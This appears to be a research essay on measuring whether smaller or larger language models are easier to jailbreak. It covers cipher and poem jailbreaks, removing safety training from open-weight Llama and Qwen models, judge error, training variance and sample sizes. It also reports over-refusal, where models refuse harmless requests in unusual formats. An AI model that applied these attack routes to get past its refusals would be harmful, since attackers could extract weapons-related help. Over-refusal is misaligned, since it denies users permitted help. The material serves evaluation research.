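The table probably understates how much Haiku lost, because a model that understands nothing can still guess some answers correctly. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge with four options per question, Haiku's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If guessing scores 25%, Haiku's accuracy above chance fell by 47%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the same correction raises the loss only from about 2% to 3%.

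Ciphers reduced the weaker models' performance most. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Successful decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers (r = 0.79). The performance loss from ciphers shrank gradually as the models became more capable, while the loss from jailbreaks in ordinary language dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. These results agree with the evidence from harmless control questions that weak models often can't read an encoded request.

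The loss also varied with the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly require recall. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Even the strongest models may therefore give noticeably worse help with a long project than with a single question.

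The study measured what each model can do inside a jailbreak, but not how often it would refuse a harmful request there. The results also apply to harmful questions only if the losses on harmless ones carry over. None of the 28 jailbreaks used verse, so the results don't show whether Haiku's few harmful answers to poems were any good. Based on these results, though, a small model that falls for a cipher will probably give the attacker a poor answer.

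### Expected harm

One way to combine willingness with quality is to multiply them:

expected harm per request = ASR × average worth of a harmful answer,

where worth runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a complete one. Suppose a small model has an ASR of 40% and its harmful answers are worth 0.2 on average. Its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A large model with an ASR of 10% and answers worth 0.9 has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The large model is four times as hard to jailbreak but slightly more dangerous per request.

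The result is sensitive to the guess about quality. If the small model's answers were worth 0.25 instead of 0.2, its expected harm would be 0.10 and the order would reverse. Multiplying also treats five fragments as equal to one complete set of instructions, although a criminal might be able to use only the complete set.

FAR.AI's published data allow a rough version of this calculation with real models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. In Meta's Llama 3 models, accuracy on the chemistry questions rose steadily with size, from 40% at 1B to 73% at 405B, or from 20% to 64% after correcting for guessing.

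They measured willingness separately, with 312 plain requests about chemical weapons. They then trained each model to stop refusing and repeated both tests. Compliance rose from 3% to 55% in the 1B model and from 6% to 86% in the 405B model, while chemistry knowledge hardly changed. The product of accuracy and compliance was then about 0.22 for the 1B model and 0.64 for the 405B model. A large open-weight model is therefore more dangerous than a small one when a user can remove its safety training, even if it refuses more reliably with that training intact.

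The Llama models with intact safety training show no simple trend with size. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 complied with 2% of the plain chemistry requests, the 70B version with 41% and the 405B version with 6%. Pal found that the same 70B model answered only 3.4% of plain harmful requests, so the different questions may explain the gap. A language model wrote FAR.AI's questions, and some are ambiguous enough that a well-behaved model might answer them.

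Qwen2.5 is closer to the invented example, because its small models comply far more often but have much less knowledge. The last two columns of the table show the published accuracy corrected for guessing.

| Qwen2.5 model | Compliance with plain chemistry requests (%) | Accuracy on chemistry questions (%) | Accuracy above chance (%) | Compliance × accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 78 | 37 | 16 | 0.12 |
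| 1.5B | 67 | 44 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 7B | 39 | 50 | 33 | 0.13 |
| 32B | 18 | 61 | 48 | 0.09 |
| 72B | 20 | 64 | 52 | 0.10 |

The smallest model complied almost four times as often as the largest, but the products differ by only about a fifth. Without the correction for guessing, the smallest model would look more than twice as dangerous as the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that models with intact safeguards are about equally dangerous at every size, because refusal and knowledge improve together. The corrected Qwen figures mostly fit this conclusion, but the Llama 70B models are clear exceptions.

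These products are only a proxy for expected harm, because picking the right option on a harmless chemistry question is much easier than giving someone workable instructions. A small model might manage the first but never the second. The requests also didn't include a jailbreak. If a jailbreak reduces a small model's ability more than a large one's, as it did in the Claude models, the expected harm from the small model would be even lower.

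This adjustment narrows the gap in danger between the small and large models when the small model has the higher ASR, as in Qwen2.5. It probably widens the gap when the small model already has the lower ASR, as in the Claude models on poems.

### Refusing harmless requests too

A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses anything unusual. Testing it on harmless requests in the same disguise would reveal this. Suppose a small model refuses 90% of harmful poems and 60% of harmless ones, while a large model refuses 85% of harmful poems and 5% of harmless ones. The small model refuses slightly more harmful poems, but it is much worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Its advantage would probably disappear if its developer made it less quick to refuse.

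Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, notes that most safety benchmarks test only whether a model helps when it shouldn't. Its study of requests from cybersecurity defenders found that models could refuse legitimate work because it contained vocabulary associated with attacks. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used tests of over-refusal, also rely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They are useful for comparing how models treat plainly worded requests, but a model could do well on both and still refuse every harmless request written as a poem or in cipher.

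Some evidence suggests that models that give fewer harmful replies also over-refuse more. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four large models on a Chinese safety benchmark. The two with the fewest unsafe replies, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 11.1% and MiniMax-M2.5 at 12.9%, also had much higher rates of refusal and apparent over-refusal than DeepSeek-V3.2. But these are large models from different developers, so the comparison can't show whether small models over-refuse more than large ones.

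The most relevant hint within a single model family is OpenAI's warning about over-refusal in Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Without results on a matching set of harmless cyber requests, nobody outside the company can tell how much of Luna's lead over Sol on cyber jailbreaks comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones rather than from refusing too much.

The same problem affects scores that show no difference between sizes. *aiXamine* (2026) gives four Qwen3.5 models, from 9 to 122 billion parameters, between 98.7 and 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Yet *JailBound* got harmful answers from the 9B model with 35% of its prompts before any optimisation. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so both results could be right. The Qwen3.5 models may have learned to recognise well-known jailbreak formats and refuse whatever is inside them. Asking harmless questions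 in those formats would test this.

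## What a few model pairs can and cannot show

A single well-tested pair is enough to show that a smaller model can resist a simple jailbreak better than a larger one. GPT-5 nano did better than GPT-5 on poems, for example. The larger gpt-oss model did better than the smaller one, which is equally good evidence that the reverse can happen. A claim about models in general is harder to support. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers mostly test whether some model behaves in a certain way, which one example can show, and that it is unclear how to generalise to all models.

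Most studies that compare sizes cover a few model families, with one training run per size and a judge whose error rate nobody has measured on each model. The larger gaps they report are probably real differences between the models tested, but those gaps are much weaker evidence that size caused the differences or that other model families will show the same pattern.

### Why more prompts don't replace more families

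Suppose that size has no general effect, so that in any family the smaller model is as likely to be safer as the larger one. Each family is then like a coin toss. The chance that all k families point the same way, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1/2)^k.

This is the two-sided sign test. For three families p is 0.25, so three that agree are weak evidence. Six that agree give p ≈ 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single exception makes a big difference:

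| Families | p if all agree | p if all but one agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Bisconti and colleagues cited only three families for their scale paradox, so the p-value would have been 0.25 even if all three had fitted it. The families in their full data split evenly between the two directions, which gives no reason to expect one direction over the other in a new family.

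A real tendency usually has exceptions, and these increase the number of model families needed to detect it. If the larger model were safer in 80% of families, a tester would need about 20 families for an 80% chance of a significant result. The survey of small models by Wang and colleagues, one of the broadest available, covered 15 families.

The test also assumes that the tester chose the families before seeing the results, and that the families are independent. They often aren't, because developers train on much of the same internet text and copy each other's methods. DeepSeek, for example, built its distilled models on top of Qwen and Llama. Six related families therefore provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

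More prompts can't make up for a shortage of families. Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same village tend to give similar answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth.

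If a study tests six model families on 1,200 prompts each, and the correlation within families (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is about 61. The 7,200 comparisons are then equivalent to about 118 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts raises that only to 119, while doubling the number of families raises it to 236.

### How many prompts a pair needs

A tester still needs enough prompts to measure the gap within each family. Take two models with true ASRs of 5% and 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold (a "power" of 80%), the number of prompts per model is

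n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The handwritten poetry set has only 20 prompts, which gives a statistical power below 10%. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more prompts, about 2,200 per model to tell a rate of 5% from one of 7%.

A tester needs fewer prompts if both models get the same ones and the tester analyses the difference on each prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3, the number of prompts needed falls from 430 to about 310.

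Sending 43 requests ten times each gives a tester 430 replies, but only 43 requests' worth of evidence about how the models handle requests in general. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts its error estimates for such repeats. It also corrects for every comparison the tester made, including those the tester might not report.

### Luck in training

Developers usually release only one model of each size, so released models rarely show whether a model trained again in the same way would be equally easy to jailbreak. Chang and colleagues answered this question for small models by training many copies.

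Chang and colleagues began with 25 data recipes, each a way of choosing and filtering the pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the text. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

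Each model received 3,212 published jailbreak prompts, 20 times each. These are simple jailbreaks because the prompts were the same for every model. A model's vulnerability to a prompt was the share of its coherent replies that a judge did not label as refusals. This measure tracks refusal closely, but a reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

#### Different runs have different weak spots

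Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

Even when Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, the weak spots were not the same. The average correlation among the three runs was only 0.844. Graphics chips add numbers in a slightly unpredictable order, which creates tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

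Comparing model sizes with only a handful of jailbreaks can mislead, because the jailbreaks that work best often change from one pretraining run to another. The most effective of the 91 templates in one part of the prompt set was still the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of model pairs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another run about a quarter of the time. A small model may therefore do well against a particular template because of luck in its training, and a retrained copy of the same size might not.

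#### How much the average varies

Averaging over all the prompts removes some of this luck, but not all. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in mean vulnerability among the 150 models as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of the safety examples | 19% | 11% to 37% |

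About half the variation therefore came from chance events in training. The intervals are wide, and the split depends on the judge. With a second judge, the data recipe accounted for only 23% of the variation.

In percentage points, the standard deviation was 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between orders of the safety examples. A single model's mean vulnerability is therefore typically

√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4

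points away from the average for its recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order to the full six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

The standard error of the gap between two single models is √2 × 3.44 ≈ 4.9 points, so two models trained in the same way could easily end up 5 points apart. Testing them on a million prompts would measure that gap very precisely but would not show that it was due to chance.

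#### What this means for a pair of sizes

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 150 and 300 million parameters on one of the recipes. Each size had 12 models, from three pretraining runs, each with four orders of the safety examples. Mean vulnerability was 0.78 at 150 million, 0.70 at 300 million and 0.49 at one billion.

These models had the same data recipe and safety training, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of size available. The smallest models refused about 22% of the jailbreak prompts and the largest about 51%, which goes against the idea that smaller models refuse more.

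If the smaller models vary as much as the 1B ones, one pair would be enough to detect the 29-point gap between 150 million and one billion parameters, which is about six standard errors. The 8-point gap between 150 and 300 million is less than two standard errors, so a tester with one model of each size would get the order wrong about one time in 20. A true gap of 3 or 4 points would appear reversed about a quarter of the time.

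By this standard, luck in training could explain the 5-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on poems, but probably not the 14-point gap between the gpt-oss models. The comparison is rough because the ASR of a model that answers only a few per cent of the prompts has less room to vary, so luck probably moves it by fewer points. Nobody outside the companies knows how much large commercial models vary between training runs.

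The result is also limited to one data recipe and to models with at most one billion parameters. The smaller models had shorter pretraining runs, so size was not the only difference. Some of them also came from runs that continued past their planned length, and Chang and colleagues could not confirm that every model was at the same stage of training.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

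Small samples add noise, but other errors push the result in one direction, and more data will not remove them. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published ASR comparisons fail for this reason. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the range of harmful requests, the attacker's resources and what counts as success. They say comparing two ASRs makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (which they call conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

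Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival attack. For each request, the study scored its own attack on the best of 392 replies but the rival on only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words highly randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Repeating a plain request may therefore work almost as well as a good jailbreak.

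The same 160 requests also show how an ASR can be invalid. They were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but they included questions about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests in the political category to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Requests like these could especially distort a comparison of model sizes. If a larger model is better at recognising harmless questions, it will answer more of them, and its ASR will rise because of good judgement.

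#### Judges that err more on one model

Judges cause trouble when they make different mistakes on different models. Let t be the true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes that it catches) and f its false-positive rate (the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes). The expected ASR is

observed = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally easy to jailbreak, with t = 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the first system gets an ASR of 46% and the second gets 60%. This happens if the judge has s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first system and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

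The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between a small model and a larger one. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier test of an optimised attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Someone who saw only one of these results could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about which size was safer.

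Allowing more tries per prompt makes a false positive more likely. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a judge wrongly counts a share f of failed jailbreak attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 0.02 and 20 tries, that chance is 33%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

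If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation above can be solved for the true rate:

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Pal used this correction to check how far judge error could explain the results for small and large models. Pal had not measured the error rates, and assumed a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 0.90. The lowest ASR in the study was 1.8%, for plain requests to models including Qwen2.5 72B. The highest was 70.8%, for requests in templates to Qwen2.5 0.5B. Corrected, they become

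(0.018 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%, and

(0.708 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.784, or 78.4%.

The correction halves the low figure because more than half of those few successes were probably false positives. It raises the high figure because the judge also missed some real successes.

This matters most for Pal's comparison of log-odds shifts, which measure how much the templates raised each model's odds of giving a harmful answer. A large model's plain ASR is so low that an error of one or two percentage points changes its odds a lot. Correcting the results raises the average shift from 2.33 to 2.59 for small models and from 2.00 to 2.56 for large ones, so the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03.

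The result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. At about 1.8%, the corrected ASR of the best models on plain requests falls to zero, and their log-odds shifts can no longer be calculated. Pal cites a false-positive rate of about 12% for this style of judge on its developers' test set, though a plain refusal should be easier to judge than the borderline replies in such sets.

Real error rates can be higher still. Chang and colleagues labelled 383 sampled replies to jailbreaks by hand and found that 29.7% were not refusals. Their judge had flagged 54.9%, including nearly all of the actual non-refusals but also about 37% of the rest. With this judge, a modest difference in that 37% error rate between two model sizes would be enough to create a gap of several points in their results.

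Judge error is unlikely to explain Pal's main result, though, that larger models have much lower ASRs inside templates. With the same assumed error rates, Qwen2.5 72B's ASR in templates stays at about 13%, compared with 78.4% for the 0.5B model. If the two models were really equally easy to jailbreak, the judge would have to count roughly two thirds of the small model's failed attacks as successes to produce the observed 70.8%.

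### Seven models and an uncertain trend

These problems combine in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, which tested seven open-weight models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12).

Seven models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that size does not predict robustness. The Spearman correlation is −0.64, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.95 to +0.25, which includes both a very strong advantage for larger models and a slight disadvantage. With seven models, the correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant, though −0.64 would have been enough with 11.

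Even 11 might not have been enough in practice. *GYROval* warns that when researchers rank 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time can do so 8% to 12% of the time.

The trend also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. The correlation is −0.64 when both fully and partly harmful replies count, and about +0.32 when only fully harmful replies count. Few replies were fully harmful, so this reversal is no better established than the original trend, but it shows how little can be concluded about size from these data.

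The judge was Phi-4 14B, which was also the largest of the seven models under test, and the researchers had not yet checked it against human labels. Their other judge, a keyword search, could miss refusals written with curly apostrophes because its list of refusal phrases contained only straight ones. Llama 3.1 8B often used curly apostrophes, and at least 49 of the 102 responses that the search counted as successful attacks on that model were refusals. The keyword search gave Llama 3 8B an ASR of 16.8% and Llama 3.1 8B an ASR of 40.8%, whereas Phi-4 gave them 17.2% and 18.4%.

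### Other differences that can pass for size

Even with perfect measurement, two models of different sizes usually differ in other ways that affect safety. The main ones are:

| Difference | How it can be mistaken for an effect of size | A way to control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The newer model may have had better safety training | Compare sizes released together |
| Distillation | The small model may have learned from the large one's outputs, with or without its refusals | Train every size on the same examples |
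| Quantisation (storing parameters in fewer bits) | Testers often compress only the small models | Use the same precision, or run one model both ways |
| Decoding | One model may choose its words more randomly than another | Fix the settings and the number of tries |
| Hosted filters | A hosting company may block prompts sent to the large model | Run all the models on the tester's own machines |

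Several of these often occur together, as they did when Pal compared small local models with large hosted ones. Pal also reached the hosted open-weight models through a gateway service that picks a hosting company by price, availability and speed, so the company could change between runs.

Decoding settings may matter less than they seem to when each prompt gets one try. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models changed their decision to refuse or comply on 7.8% of prompts at the least random setting and 19.4% at a more random one. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 decoding settings on two Llama 2 models and found that the single-try ASR stayed near 20%, except when word choice was extremely random. The chance that at least one of many replies was harmful did rise.

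That makes decoding a weaker explanation for the high ASRs of Pal's small models, although the experiment used plain requests and older models.

### A test that could isolate size

The cleanest approach is to train the models from scratch, as Chang and colleagues did, and change only their size. Four or more sizes would be better than two, since ASR might rise and then fall. Each size also needs several pretraining runs to separate the effect of size from chance.

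The number of runs depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. Chang and colleagues give the standard error of an average over n_B pretraining runs, each with n_P orders of the safety examples, as

SE = √[ σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B × n_P) ],

where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ_P the one between orders. With their values of 2.7 and 2.1 points, detecting a 5-point gap between two sizes with 80% power would take about eight runs per size. A 10-point gap would take two, although a careful tester would want more in order to measure the variation properly.

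Pretraining several models of the same size is feasible when the models are small. Chang and colleagues pretrained a 1B model in about 745 hours on one high-end chip, and the safety training took about 30 more. They cite about 15,000 hours on an older chip for a single 7B model, so eight runs at that size would take around 120,000 hours. Nobody is likely to pretrain eight 70B models to study jailbreaks.

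For larger sizes, the tester would have to use existing open-weight families, ideally about 20, though nine would be enough if no more than one went against the trend. Each family should have public parameter counts and at least three sizes released together. The tester should choose the families and write down the analysis plan before collecting any results.

Every model would then receive the same 430 or more harmful requests, first in plain form and then in several disguises. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) already sends the original and disguised versions of its prompts to the same system. The tester would add harmless requests in the same disguises to find out which disguises each model can understand. The disguises should include new ones and ones that developers have probably trained against. All the models would run on the same machines, with the same precision, decoding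 settings and number of tries, and without filters.

People should check a sample of replies from every model without knowing which model wrote them. Estimating a false-positive rate of around 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 failed attacks per model. The tester could then correct each model's ASR using the error rates measured on its replies, and report refusals, incoherent replies and harmful answers separately.

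For the analysis, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which allow for the fact that some groups of questions are harder than others. Adapted to this problem, such a model could be

log-odds of a harmful answer = family baseline + β × log₁₀(size) + difficulty of the request,

with a separate β for each family and each kind of disguise. The average β would measure the general effect of a tenfold increase in size, and the spread of the βs would show how much that effect varies between families. A curved term would be needed if the ASR peaked at a middle size.

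If β had the same sign in the specially trained models and in most of the released families, size would be a likely cause. If the trained models showed no trend while the released families showed trends in different directions, the developers' training choices would be a better explanation. If larger models did worse only on disguises that the smaller ones couldn't read, the smaller models would probably lose their advantage as they improved.
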